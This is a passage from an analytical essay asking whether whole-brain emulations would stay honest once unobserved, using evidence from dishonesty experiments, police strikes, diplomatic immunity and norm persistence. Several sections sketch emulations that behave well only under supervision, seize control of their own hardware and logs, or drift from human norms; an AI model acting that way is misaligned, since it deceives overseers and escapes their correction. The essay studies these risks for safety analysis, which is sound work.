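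A separate meta-analysis, *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), supports the main finding. It reviewed 565 experiments, including some with Franciscan nuns and others with maximum-security prisoners. Many participants were completely honest, and only a fraction behaved like the perfectly selfish agent of economic theory. People were more dishonest in laboratories than in the field. The exact averages are uncertain because almost every measure showed signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had probably published striking results more readily than dull ones.

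Participants who lie about a die roll may also feel that they are hurting nobody, because the money comes out of a research budget. People might be more honest when they can picture a victim.

### The lost wallets

The lost-wallet experiment, which Alain Cohn and colleagues published in 2019, had an obvious victim. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Each assistant claimed to have found the wallet on the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were transparent and contained a grocery list, a key and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also contained the equivalent of about $13.

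Employees contacted the owner about 51% of the wallets with money and only 40% of those without, although economists surveyed by the researchers had not expected money to make people more honest. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried wallets with about $94, and employees emailed the owner about 72% of them. In a survey, people said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing. Employees also reported wallets more often when they contained a key, which was useless to anyone but the owner. This suggests that they cared about the owner as well as about their own self-image.

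The employees were less hidden than Glaucon's shepherd, because the assistant had seen their faces and a colleague might have been watching. Cohn and colleagues found that neither security cameras nor the presence of other people explained the pattern, but they couldn't rule out a general worry about being caught.

Other researchers criticised the comparison between countries. Reporting rates varied widely, and China's was among the lowest, but Cohn and colleagues counted a wallet as reported only if the employee sent an email. When a Chinese team repeated the experiment in 2023, employees again sent few emails but kept most of the wallets safe for the owner to collect. Email rates are therefore a poor way to rank countries by honesty. The evidence for the effect of money is stronger, because Cohn and colleagues compared wallets with and without money in the same country.

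### Cooperation without punishment

Economists study cooperation with the public-goods game. In a 2002 experiment, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. For every unit that a student put into a common project, each of the four members got 0.4 units back. The group therefore got back 1.6 units for every unit contributed, but the contributor lost 0.6. The group earned the most if everyone contributed everything, but each student earned more by contributing nothing. The researchers reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice and no one could build a reputation.

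Without punishment, contributions fell from round to round, and in the last round 59% of students contributed nothing. In other rounds, students could pay one unit to take three away from another member of their group. Contributions then rose, and in the last of these rounds 39% of students contributed everything they had. Students paid to punish free riders even though they would never meet them again, so the punishers were also acting against their own interest.

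The students didn't know each other's names in either condition. Punishment worked because they could see what each member had contributed and take money from that member. For emulations, this suggests that enforcement doesn't require knowing which person or copy is behind an act, as long as the victims can trace it to an account holding something that can be taken away.

Contributions could have declined even if only some participants were selfish. In a related experiment, about half of the participants were willing to contribute more if others did, while about 30% contributed nothing whatever the others did. People who match others' contributions cut back when they see free riders, so a selfish minority can end cooperation among people who would otherwise have kept contributing.

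### Findings that did not hold up

Several famous results about unobserved honesty have proved unreliable. In 2012 a team including Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely reported that people lied less on a form if they signed it before filling it in rather than after. In 2020 the team published its own failed replications. A year later other researchers showed that one of the original experiments, on car insurance, used fabricated data, and the journal retracted the paper.

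In 2008, Ariely and two colleagues also reported that people cheated less on a number puzzle after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. On average, these people claimed 1.45 fewer correct answers than people who had recalled books they had read at school. When 19 laboratories repeated the experiment with 4,674 people, those who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

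The evidence that pictures of eyes make people behave better is mixed. In 2006, researchers in Newcastle found that people paid nearly three times as much for their drinks at an unattended honesty box when there was a picture of eyes above it. Later meta-analyses found no reliable effect on generosity, although one review concluded that the pictures do reduce antisocial behaviour such as littering.

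These failures leave little reason to rely on simple measures such as signatures, reminders or posters to keep emulations honest when nobody can check on them. The findings that have held up mostly come from experiments that changed what people could do, what they could gain or who could find out.

### One mind copied many times

Some people would clearly misuse the ring, but Glaucon was wrong to think that everyone would. When nobody could trace what they did, about two in five of the Swiss participants seem to have told the truth even when it cost them money, and about one in five lied to get as much money as they could.

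This variation matters more for emulations than for ordinary populations. Suppose that one person in five would take everything they could when unobserved. A town of 1,000 people would then contain about 200 such people, and rarely fewer than 175 or more than 225. But if someone scanned one person at random and ran 1,000 copies who all behaved alike, there would be an 80% chance that none of the copies would take everything and a 20% chance that all of them would, even though the average over many such groups of copies would still be 200.

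Copies would diverge, so they wouldn't behave exactly alike. If *p* is the chance that any one of *n* copies takes everything, and *r* is the correlation between what one copy does and what another does, the standard deviation of the number of takers is

√(*n p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*)).

With 1,000 copies and *p* at 0.2, the standard deviation is about 13 if the copies act independently, as strangers would, and 400 if they all act alike. Even if *r* is only 0.2, it is about 179. Newly forked copies facing the same choice would probably be much more alike than an *r* of 0.2 implies.

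This uniformity could be good or bad. A lineage copied from a very honest person might contain almost no thieves, unlike any human town. But human institutions also rely on a mixture of people, because an honest clerk may report a dishonest colleague who steals. A lineage copied from a dishonest person might have nobody who would report a theft. Cooperation could also be unusually high or low. Copies of someone who contributes when others do might keep contributing indefinitely, while copies of a free rider could exploit only each other and any humans they worked with.

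Someone choosing whom to scan would want to know whether a candidate is honest. A single reported die roll can't show this, because an honest person may have rolled the best number. Repeated trials are more informative, since an honest person would report ten winning coin tosses out of ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Some researchers have also used hidden codes to match each person's claimed score on a puzzle to their real one. These measures seem to capture a lasting trait, as Cohn and Michel Maréchal found in 2018 that pupils who cheated in such a task were also more likely to misbehave at school.

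### Small stakes and short visits

All of these experiments offered small rewards. Lying hardly increased as the stakes rose to $50, and people returned wallets more often when they held more money. These results are reassuring, but an emulation might be tempted by control of a company or a government, and nobody knows whether someone who turns down $50 would turn down that much power. An emulation could also face temptation far more often. A person who resists 99 times in 100 would give in about ten times over a thousand independent temptations.

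The experiments also lasted no more than an hour or two, and most participants were students who had grown up among people who would punish them for lying or stealing. They brought habits from that life into the laboratory and returned to it afterwards. Their honesty shows that internalised norms can guide people for a short time without an observer, but not that the norms would last for years of subjective time in a world where nobody enforced them.

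An emulation that controlled its own hardware and logs would also escape far more constraints than the participants in Hoffman's dictator game did. They could keep ten dollars unseen, but they were still subject to the law and would have faced arrest for a crime such as robbery.

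## What happens when the police stop working?

A police strike comes closer to removing the law than any laboratory experiment can, because enforcement can mostly vanish within hours while the residents keep the same characters, neighbours and incomes. Strikes are also better evidence of how police affect crime than comparisons between cities. Cities often hire officers because crime is rising, so a city with many police may have a lot of crime even if the police prevent plenty of it. The timing of a strike over pay has little to do with crime, so if crime suddenly jumps, the officers' absence is probably the cause.

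However, a police strike removes only one constraint. People in the city still have reputations, jobs and families. They can still die, and someone they rob may shoot them.

### Four studies from Brazil

Most of the good evidence comes from Brazil, where a uniformed force called the Military Police patrols the streets. The constitution forbids its officers to strike, but they have walked out more than fifty times since 1997. Officers in Ceará, a north-eastern state of nearly nine million people, walked out on 19 February 2020 after rejecting a pay offer. Police associations said about 65% of officers took part. The federal government sent up to 2,500 soldiers, so the total number of police and soldiers on the streets fell by perhaps half. The officers returned to work on 2 March.

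*What happens when the police go on strike?* (Aziani, 2022) used five years of weekly counts to forecast how many homicides Ceará would have had without the strike. There were 201 homicides in the first week, 197% more than the forecast of 68, and 137 in the second, 110% more than the forecast of 65. A second forecasting method gave increases of 252% and 144%. In the week after the strike there were 72 homicides, the same as in the week before it.

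Aziani also compared Ceará with Alagoas, a similarly violent state whose police kept working. Homicides rose there too, from an average of 22.6 a week to 36.5, perhaps because the first week of the strike included Carnival. The forecasts may therefore overstate what the strike did. But even after allowing for the rise in Alagoas, homicides in Ceará more than doubled. (The paper gives this increase as 76% to 105%, but those figures are differences between logarithms, and they work out at about 114% to 184%.)

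Two earlier strikes had similar effects. Around New Year 2012, Ceará lost 70% to 90% of its patrols for six days, and a few weeks later Bahia lost 33% to 50% for twelve days. *Three Essays on The Economics of Crime Prevention* (Guerra, 2023) compared both states with similar areas in two nearby states. Murders rose by 124% and robberies by 202% in Ceará, compared with 78% and 44% in Bahia. Violence returned to its usual level when the strikes ended.

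The typical strike seems to do less damage. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) analysed daily death records covering 29 Military Police strikes since 2000. Homicides were 45% higher than average during the strikes, and about 65% higher on the second and third days. Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists in traffic accidents did not rise, so the extra homicides were probably not part of a general rise in deaths. *Police and Crime* (Cardoso and Resende, 2018) studied 13 strikes across 3,597 municipalities and found a much smaller increase of 16%.

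| Study | Strikes | Data | Increase in homicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziani | Ceará, 2020 | Weekly | 110% to 252% |
| Guerra | Ceará, 2011–12 | Daily | 124% |
| Guerra | Bahia, 2012 | Daily | 78% |
| Mancha | 29 strikes since 2000 | Daily | 45% |
| Cardoso and Resende | 13 strikes, 2010–2014 | Monthly | 16% |

Part of the difference is arithmetic. Cardoso and Resende had monthly data, but their strikes lasted only two to twelve days. If the rest of the month is normal, then

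monthly increase = increase on strike days × days of strike ÷ 30,

so a six-day strike that doubled the number of killings would raise the month's total by only 20%.

The studies also cover different kinds of strike. Ceará's strikes were unusually large, and researchers are more likely to write a case study about a disastrous strike than a quiet one. Even the 16% estimate may be too high for a typical strike, because Cardoso and Resende counted only strikes that caused enough trouble to make the news or bring in the federal government.

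### Who commits the extra crimes?

During the two weeks of the 2020 police strike, Ceará had about 205 more homicides than Aziani's main forecast. Even if five people took part in each extra homicide, they would make up only about one in 9,000 residents, so almost nobody in the state killed anyone, even with half the usual policing.

The few who did kill still made the state much more dangerous for everyone else. Robbers and looters can have the same effect. Cardoso and Resende report that during a police strike in Espírito Santo in February 2017, 62 people were murdered in two days, more than 600 vehicles were stolen, and 300 shops were emptied by looters. Nobody knows how many people looted, but Cardoso and Resende suspect that some of them were not criminals in ordinary times.

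Gangs account for many of the killings. In 2020 two of them were fighting over drug routes through Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. *Essays on criminal gangs, police and illegal markets* (Mancha, 2023) reports that daily homicides rose by 69% in the areas they disputed, and that 66% of the victims there were suspected gang members. Mancha inferred gang membership from court records, which is a rough method because many people with a criminal record belong to no gang. About half of the homicide victims he could identify in Ceará between 2014 and 2020 had a record.

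Mancha also offers a simple model of why a strike might start a gang war. A gang attacks its rival if

*pV* − *L* − *cF* > *Q*,

where *V* is the value of the whole territory, *p* is the gang's chance of winning it, *L* is the cost of fighting, *c* is the chance that the police step in, *F* is what the gang loses if they do, and *Q* is the value of the share it already holds. Suppose that the territory is worth 100 and the gang holds half of it. It has a 60% chance of winning, fighting costs 5, and police intervention would cost 20. If the police step in half the time, attacking is worth 60 − 5 − 10 = 45, so the gang is better off keeping its 50. If a strike cuts the chance of intervention to 10%, attacking is worth 53. Each gang can also see that its rival has just become more likely to attack, which is a reason to strike first.

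In this model, the gangs' values are the same before and after the strike. They kept the peace because war would not have benefited them, and an observer who mistook their restraint for goodwill would have been badly wrong about what they would do next. Emulations that behave well under supervision could give the same false impression.

Gang rivalry can't explain all of the violence, though. Guerra found that murders more than doubled during Ceará's earlier strike, when a single gang dominated the drug trade. Mancha found a smaller increase in that strike than in the later one, and takes this as support for the model.

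Guerra also found that car robberies, in which the thief threatens the driver, rose about fivefold in Ceará, while thefts of unattended cars hardly changed. *Less Policing, More Violence* (Guerra, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found no significant rise in other thefts or in sexual assaults in either state. Some victims may not have reported crimes because the police were on strike. This is less likely for cars, because owners usually need a police report to claim on their insurance. It seems that patrols had been keeping some thieves from using violence, and that these thieves began using it within days.

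### Patrols and detectives

The strikes' large effect on murder is surprising, because killers in Brazil are rarely convicted even in normal times. Cardoso and Resende cite an estimate that the authorities solve only about 5% of homicides. A strike can hardly have reduced the chance of conviction by much, but it did remove officers who might have caught a killer in the act.

Mancha's results fit this explanation. He also examined 194 strikes by the Civil Police, the detectives who investigate crimes after they happen, and found no significant effect on homicides.

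Adding police seems to affect a different mix of crimes. Mancha's 2023 thesis also examined a rapid-response squad that Ceará extended from its capital to smaller towns. Robberies fell a great deal, but the effects on other crimes were smaller or not statistically significant. However, the squad differed from an ordinary patrol. *Building Capacity from Within* (Mancha, Weintraub and Monteiro, 2026) describes it as a selective unit, of a kind with its own recruitment, incentives and oversight.

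The contrast between patrols and detectives suggests that being visibly able to stop an emulation during an act may matter more in the short run than investigating afterwards. Whoever runs the hardware could be better able to do this than any patrol, as long as they are watching and can react in time.

### Copenhagen in 1944 and Montreal in 1969

The longest modern case comes from occupied Denmark, where the Germans arrested the entire police force in September 1944. An unarmed watch corps replaced it for the rest of the war and could do little unless it caught a criminal in the act. In *General Prevention*, the Norwegian jurist Andenaes (1952) took his account of what followed from Jørgen Trolle, who then headed the state prosecutor's office in Copenhagen.

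Copenhagen had ten reported robberies in all of 1939 and about ten a month by 1943, under wartime conditions. After the arrests the number soon passed 100 a month and kept rising, and insurers' payments for theft rose at least tenfold. Courts imposed much harsher sentences on the few robbers they convicted, but this did not stop the increase.

Other crimes, including embezzlement, fraud, rape and other sex offences, do not seem to have risen notably. Andenaes points out that the victim of a fraud or an embezzlement usually knows who did it. A cashier who emptied the till in 1944 could expect a visit from the police once they returned, whereas a masked robber could not. Being identifiable also restrained the students in the public-goods experiments, and the Danish case suggests that it can deter people even when the penalty is months away.

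The war may explain part of the rise in Danish robberies, since goods were scarce and robbery had already risen about twelvefold before the police disappeared. But robbery then rose another tenfold within months, and wartime conditions alone could explain that only if they had worsened very suddenly.

Disorder broke out in Montreal within hours when the city's police stopped work over pay on 7 October 1969. The strike lasted about sixteen hours, and firefighters joined it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who grew up there and believed in anarchism as a teenager, describes the day in *The Blank Slate*. The first bank robbery came that morning, and by the end of the day robbers had hit six banks and looters about a hundred shops. Taxi drivers attacked the garage of a limousine company that had taken their airport business, and someone shot a provincial police officer dead in the fighting. The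 army and the provincial police restored order that night.

Much of Montreal's violence grew out of an existing grievance. The taxi drivers had long been in dispute with the company, and the police strike gave them an opportunity to act on it. Gangs in Fortaleza did something similar. Losing the police seems to be most dangerous where people already have a reason to fight, so emulations with a serious complaint against their owners might be more dangerous than contented ones made from the same person.

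### Cases in which crime did not rise

Some police strikes have little visible effect on crime. The sociologist Erdwin Pfuhl compared property crime before, during and after strikes in eleven American cities in the late 1960s and 1970s, and found no consistent increase. His study was purely descriptive, so it could have missed a moderate effect. American cities also often kept some patrols running during strikes, using senior officers or officers from other forces.

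A slowdown in New York is a more famous counterexample. In December 2014, after a gunman killed two officers, the city's police sharply cut back on arrests and summonses for several weeks. Armitage (2026) puts the fall in arrests at 66% in *The Last Time the NYPD Refused to Do Their Job*, an activist's newsletter, but press reports at the time gave that figure for a single week. The political scientists Christopher Sullivan and Zachary O'Keeffe found in 2017 that complaints of major crimes fell by 3% to 6% during the slowdown. They suggested that aggressive policing of minor offences might cause serious crime.

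The economist Aaron Chalfin and two colleagues disputed this. They showed that the neighbourhoods where policing fell the most were not the ones where crime fell the most, and they found little evidence that the slowdown raised or lowered major crime. In any case, New York's officers continued to patrol and answer emergency calls, so the effects of handing out fewer tickets are little guide to what people would do without police.

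Disasters provide better evidence that people can behave well when the authorities are overwhelmed. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli spent decades studying floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, and concluded that looting after them is rare. He and Russell Dynes observed that local people looted openly in American riots, with their neighbours' approval, while the few looters after disasters tended to be outsiders who acted in secret and whom other people condemned. Rumour often makes disasters sound worse than they are. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, newspapers reported mass murder among people sheltering in the Superdome, but officials who cleared the building found no sign of it.

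Quarantelli himself studied one exception, the large-scale looting on the Caribbean island of St Croix after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. He blamed the extent of the destruction, deep social inequality and a weak police force. Another exception followed the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, when crowds in Concepción emptied supermarkets, and some people took televisions and washing machines as well as food. The government imposed a curfew and sent in the army. Some residents returned stolen goods after the police threatened to search houses.

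These cases contradict the studies of strikes less than they seem to. Unlike a strike, a disaster gives people a common problem and a reason to help one another. Aid and soldiers are also usually on the way. The hopeful lesson for emulations is that shared danger can strengthen cooperation when enforcement is weak. That would depend on whether emulations saw humans as being in the same danger, and an emulation with a backup in another city might not be in danger at all.

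### Who keeps order without a state?

Communities can also keep order for long periods with little help from the state. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with cattle that strayed onto one another's land. Most of them ignored the law on stray cattle, and many had it wrong. They followed a local norm that good neighbours look after their own animals and make up for any damage. Neighbours first gossiped about anyone who broke the norm. If that failed, they might threaten or harm his cattle. The ranchers expected to live beside one another for years, and they could still call the sheriff.

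Somalia had no working national police force after its government collapsed in 1991. The economist Peter Leeson compared 18 measures of welfare from the last years of the dictatorship with those from the early 2000s, and found that 14 had improved. This is weaker evidence for statelessness than it sounds, because the dictatorship had been unusually brutal, health was improving in much of the world, and the comparison skips the civil war and famine in between. Somalis also still had ways to enforce rules. Clan elders judged disputes under customary law, relatives had to help pay compensation for a kinsman's crime, and the clans had armed men to back their claims.

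Prison gangs work in a similar way. According to the political economist David Skarbek, prisoners in California once relied on an informal code, which worked because there were few enough of them to know one another's reputations. As the prisons filled with strangers, gangs took over. If a member doesn't pay a drug debt, his gang has to pay it or punish him, so a creditor only needs to know the gang's reputation. *Killing in the Slums* describes how criminal groups in Rio de Janeiro's favelas, where about a fifth of the city lives, settle disputes, police the streets and collect taxes.

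So in each of these places somebody still supplied force. Substitutes for the police appear quickly, and some are terrible. Soldiers reached Ceará within days, but the gangs there did not keep the peace, and Cardoso and Resende mention signs that death squads became more active during strikes. Andenaes expected that if the state stopped punishing crime entirely, large gangs would divide the country, tax its people and protect them from rival gangs.

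Emulations might develop their own enforcers. A lineage could act like a clan or a prison gang, paying for the damage any of its copies did and disciplining the copy responsible. It would have a reason to do this only if outsiders could refuse to deal with it or take something it valued. Humans might have no say in the resulting order if the strongest lineages didn't need to trade with humans and had nothing to fear from them.

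### Why strikes are a poor guide to permanent absence

Everyone in a strike expects the police to come back. A murderer in Ceará had to consider that detectives might still be looking for him in March, and honest residents had little reason to change their habits for what would probably be a week or two. For both reasons, strikes make life without police look safer than it would be if the police were gone permanently.

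But other effects can make a short strike more violent than a long absence of police. Gangs may rush to settle scores that they would otherwise have settled over the following year, because the opportunity is rare. Communities also have little time to organise the kind of defence that Ellickson's ranchers and the Somali clans had developed. It would therefore be a mistake to extrapolate a yearly murder rate from two weeks in Ceará.

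People's habits may take longer to change than any police strike lasts. Trolle saw the crime wave in Copenhagen spread in stages, from the existing underworld to weaker people who noticed that crimes were going unpunished. Andenaes describes the same process at a Norwegian military arsenal, where boys heard from friends how easy it was to steal and then tried it. He thought the full effect of weaker punishment on thefts and frauds would take a generation or more to appear, because punishment also teaches people what to regard as wrong. This is his judgement, and no police strike has lasted long enough to test it.

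Running emulations faster than human brains would make the human evidence even harder to apply. An emulation running 100 times faster, which is far beyond what today's hardware could manage, would experience twelve days, the length of the 2020 strike, in less than three real hours. If soldiers took two days to arrive, that would be more than six months for the emulation.

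## Do internalised norms last when enforcement is gone?

Some people who obeyed the law during Ceará's police strike did so because they had internalised norms, not only because they expected the police to return. Such norms are the best reason to expect decent conduct from an emulation that has escaped external constraints. But they would have to last much longer than a strike, perhaps without other people to reinforce them.

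### How outside rules become inner ones

In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman published an experiment on what makes agreement last. Students at a Black college heard a recorded speaker give an opinion about the future of such colleges. Some students believed the speaker controlled their college's funding, and they agreed with him mainly on questionnaires he would see. Others heard the same opinion from an admired student leader and agreed in private too, but their agreement faded within a week or two. Agreement lasted best among students who thought the speaker was an expert. Kelman concluded that people keep a view for good only when it fits what they already value. Views they adopt to belong to a group depend on the group, so emulations that stop living among humans might lose them.

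People also obey rules because they think that whoever made the rules has a right to be obeyed. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and questioned 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. Their sense of right and wrong predicted their answers best. Belief that the law was legitimate also helped to predict them, while the risk of punishment added little. Belief in the law's legitimacy depended largely on whether people thought the police and courts treated people fairly.

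Tyler relied on people's reports of their own minor offences, so his results may not apply to serious crime. Legitimacy is also a fragile basis for an emulation's good conduct, because someone who respected the courts as a citizen might lose that respect after waking up as a company's property.

Habits don't depend on belief. Someone who has returned extra change for thirty years may do it without thinking, and an emulation of that person would start with the same habit.

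### Diplomats who could park anywhere

Diplomatic immunity once gave United Nations diplomats in New York something like Glaucon's ring, because the police could ticket their cars but nobody could make them pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, compared the records of diplomats from 149 countries, who ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets between November 1997 and the end of 2002. In late 2002 the city began removing diplomatic licence plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98%. The table shows some of the countries.

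| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats seem to have brought norms from home. Fisman and Miguel estimate that diplomats from a country with as little corruption as Norway would commit about 80% fewer violations than those from a country as corrupt as Nigeria, although neither group had to pay. But the simple correlation between a country's corruption score and its diplomats' tickets was weak, at 0.18, and diplomats from Colombia and Ecuador had almost no tickets despite their countries' poor scores.

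Fisman and Miguel found little sign that the well-behaved diplomats were acting out of fear of trouble at home. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking violations, and a former city official said that missions hardly ever punished their staff for parking tickets. Colleagues could still see where a diplomat parked, so reputation may have played some part.

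Feelings about the hosts may also matter. Diplomats from countries that received American economic aid had about half as many violations as diplomats from otherwise similar countries. Fisman and Miguel suggest goodwill as the reason, though a wish to keep the aid could also explain it.

Violations rose the longer a diplomat stayed. Fisman and Miguel describe the increase as 8.4% a month, but their equation uses the logarithm of time, so that

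violations per month ∝ (months in New York)^0.084.

After a year, a diplomat would then commit about 23% more violations per month than after the first month. The proportional rise was steepest for diplomats from less corrupt countries, and was about 46% for a country with Norway's corruption score. Even after that rise, a diplomat from such a country would commit almost no violations. The difference in the rise between less and more corrupt countries was also no longer statistically significant when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record.

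They interpret the pattern as partial erosion of the norms from home. Newcomers may also have taken time to learn that they really were immune, in which case some of their early restraint was caution. The diplomats' behaviour is encouraging evidence, but only about a few years of impunity for a small offence. The diplomats had also grown up in their home countries, worked among compatriots and would eventually go back.

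### Honesty in dishonest countries

If norms depend on what people see around them, private honesty should be weaker where rule-breaking is common. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, gave the private die-roll task to 2,568 students in 23 countries. They ranked the countries by their levels of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, at least eight years before the experiments. The students were too young in 2003 to have contributed to those levels.

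Honest reports would have earned 2.5 units on average, and the most profitable lie earned 5. Students from countries with less rule-breaking claimed 3.17 on average, compared with 3.53 for students from countries with more. The first group therefore took about 27% of the possible gain from lying, and the second took about 41%.

Each student rolled the die twice but had to report the first roll. Students who reported the better of the two rolls would be bending the rule without inventing a number, and would claim 3.47 on average. In the countries with more rule-breaking, the average claim was very close to this. The estimated share of completely honest students ranged from 4% to 87% and was lower where rule-breaking was common. The share who lied as much as they could averaged about 16% and had no clear relation to rule-breaking in the country.

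So a dishonest society seems to affect how far people can bend a rule and still think of themselves as honest, more than it affects how many will take everything. An emulation's norms might loosen similarly, through small exceptions that its fellow copies also make. The study can't show what caused the differences, because honest people may also build better institutions. Limits on a country's rulers in the 1890s also predicted its students' honesty, which suggests that some of the cause goes back generations.

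### Norms that outlive a state

The Habsburg Empire collapsed in 1918, and its old border now runs through several countries, including Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Within each country, people on both sides have lived under the same national institutions for about a century. Sascha Becker and three colleagues compared people living near the border and reported in 2016 that those on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and paid them fewer bribes. The difference disappeared when the researchers deliberately drew the border in the wrong place. They think the difference comes from the empire's well-respected local administration.

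Sara Lowes and three colleagues found the opposite in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Kuba Kingdom, founded in the early seventeenth century, had courts with juries, a police force and taxes, unlike the villages and chiefdoms around it. In experiments published in 2017, people whose ancestors came from the kingdom cheated more for money than people whose ancestors lived just outside it. Lowes and colleagues suggest that parents put less effort into teaching children to restrain themselves when the state enforces the rules.

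The two results may be compatible. Habsburg rule could have left behind a belief that officials are honest. Such a belief sustains itself, because people who expect an honest clerk don't offer bribes, and clerks who aren't offered bribes stay honest. The Kuba experiments, by contrast, tested private restraint with no official involved. But each study covers only one state, and the economist Morgan Kelly has shown that such studies often overstate their certainty because neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons.

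Neither study tracked one person's norms over a century. The people who lived under the Habsburgs are dead, and any norms that survived did so because parents taught them and communities kept practising them.

### How quickly norms can weaken

Habits can also change within a single laboratory session. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand, in *Habits of Virtue* (2016), had people play a game in which each of two players could pay a cost to help the other. For some players, each round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another round with the same partner, and for others the chance was 1/8. With a chance *q*, a game lasts on average

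1 / (1 − *q*) rounds,

which is 8 rounds in one case and about 1.1 in the other. In the long games cooperation could pay, because a partner could retaliate against selfishness. Everyone then played the same one-off games with strangers. People who came from the long games gave more, trusted more and were readier to punish selfishness, though they no longer had anything to gain by it.

The carry-over was strongest among people who tended to go with their first answer in a reasoning test. A sped-up emulation with plenty of time to think might therefore be quicker to notice that an old habit no longer benefits it. But the experiment measured generosity only minutes after the first games, and habits formed over decades are presumably harder to change.

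A light penalty can weaken a norm, and the norm may not recover when the penalty is removed. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them introduced a fine of about $3 for parents who collected their children late, and late pick-ups roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, late pick-ups stayed at the higher level. Apparently parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy, and they did not go back to feeling guilty about it when the fine ended.

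New York's diplomats reacted to enforcement very differently, probably because losing a licence plate is a serious penalty and few of the worst offenders had felt guilty to begin with. Owners who charged emulations a small fee for breaking a rule might get less obedience than if they relied on conscience alone. However, the day-care study covered only ten centres and lasted only 20 weeks.

People also learn from minor offences whether anyone would respond to a major one. The Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah wrote for AI safety researchers, describes a model of this by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the model, a member of a group gains 1 when a bystander is willing to punish wrongdoers and loses 1 when the bystander is not. If a share *p* of bystanders would punish, then membership is worth

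*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so people should leave once fewer than half would. Trivial rules, such as dress codes, give members more chances to see who punishes. Groups with many trivial rules recover faster from a false alarm, but they also break up sooner when most members really have stopped enforcing anything. If emulations behaved like this, fast ones could discover that nobody was enforcing the rules, and act on it, within hours of clock time.

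### An adult who lives for centuries

An emulation would begin with an adult's norms, much as the diplomats did when they arrived in New York. At 100 times human speed, it would then experience a century in one calendar year.

Nobody has observed a human character over that long. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 studies in 2000 and found that traits measured about seven years apart correlated at roughly 0.74 in people over fifty, the most stable age group. If every seven years brought an independent change of that size, the correlation after *n* such periods would be

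0.74^*n*,

which is about 0.01 after a century. This is too pessimistic, because some of the apparent change is measurement error. If the tests had a reliability of 0.8, the true correlation over seven years would be about 0.93, and after a century about 0.3. Studies that follow people for decades also suggest that the correlation levels off above zero. Personality traits are only a rough guide to norms, but these figures give little reason to assume that an emulation would keep its character for centuries.

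Emulations would have an advantage over human societies, which must pass norms from parents to children who may not accept them. An emulation would still remember the childhood in which it learned them. But human adults also have neighbours, employers and children who expect things of them. In a community made up of one person's copies, the peers, role models and critics would all share the same blind spots. If every copy relaxed a rule at about the same time, they might not notice. An owner could guard against this by occasionally restarting an early backup and asking it to judge its successors' behaviour.

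Norms can also change across a lineage without any copy changing its mind, because somebody has to decide which copies continue. Suppose that 1% of the copies are willing to cut corners, and that an owner who likes quick results makes 10% more copies of them each month than of the rest. After *n* months, the ratio of corner-cutters to others is

(1/99) × 1.1^*n*,

and they become the majority after about four years. The owner need not want dishonest workers, or even know which ones they are. Competition between groups of copies could have the same effect. Deliberate selection for honesty would follow the same arithmetic, provided that the owner could measure honesty.

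Restarting copies from a trusted backup every day would prevent both drift and selection, but the copies would lose everything they had learned since the backup. It could also make them easier to exploit. Sharmake Farah argues in a forum comment that uploads could be easier to manipulate than biological people, because someone can reset them to a known and vulnerable state and try again. A human victim becomes suspicious after a con artist's first few attempts, but an emulation that forgot each failed attempt would not.

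### Values in unfamiliar territory

A norm could also survive intact but give no useful guidance in a strange enough situation. Wei Dai made this argument in two December 2018 posts, which are listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety*. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Dai expects human values to have similar weaknesses, because they too formed in a narrow range of situations. Sudden power, new kinds of addiction, or very persuasive bad arguments could take people outside that range.

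For example, Dai imagines a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. Is it wrong to shut the game down? Does saving the game first help if nobody will ever resume it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? Most people have no firm intuitions about these questions, and emulations would face them daily when dealing with their own copies and backups.

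Shah agreed that the problem exists but thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly, notice that a situation is unfamiliar and distrust their first reaction. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but replied that both can fail in the same direction, as they did in people who joined cults or supported the Nazis.

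Another reader saw reasoning as the greater danger, because people may reason their way to the conclusion that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age. The best protection then is a gut feeling that mass killing is wrong. This seems right for familiar kinds of harm, and it is a reason to hope that an emulation would keep its revulsion at violence. Gut feelings are less help with new kinds of harm, such as deleting a copy, because people don't have any about them.

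A third objection was that a person's values can't be mistaken by their own standard. Dai answered that if someone's judgements become close to random in a strange setting, there is no good reason to treat them as the person's real values. Whether they are real values hardly matters for people living alongside emulations, who would face the consequences either way.

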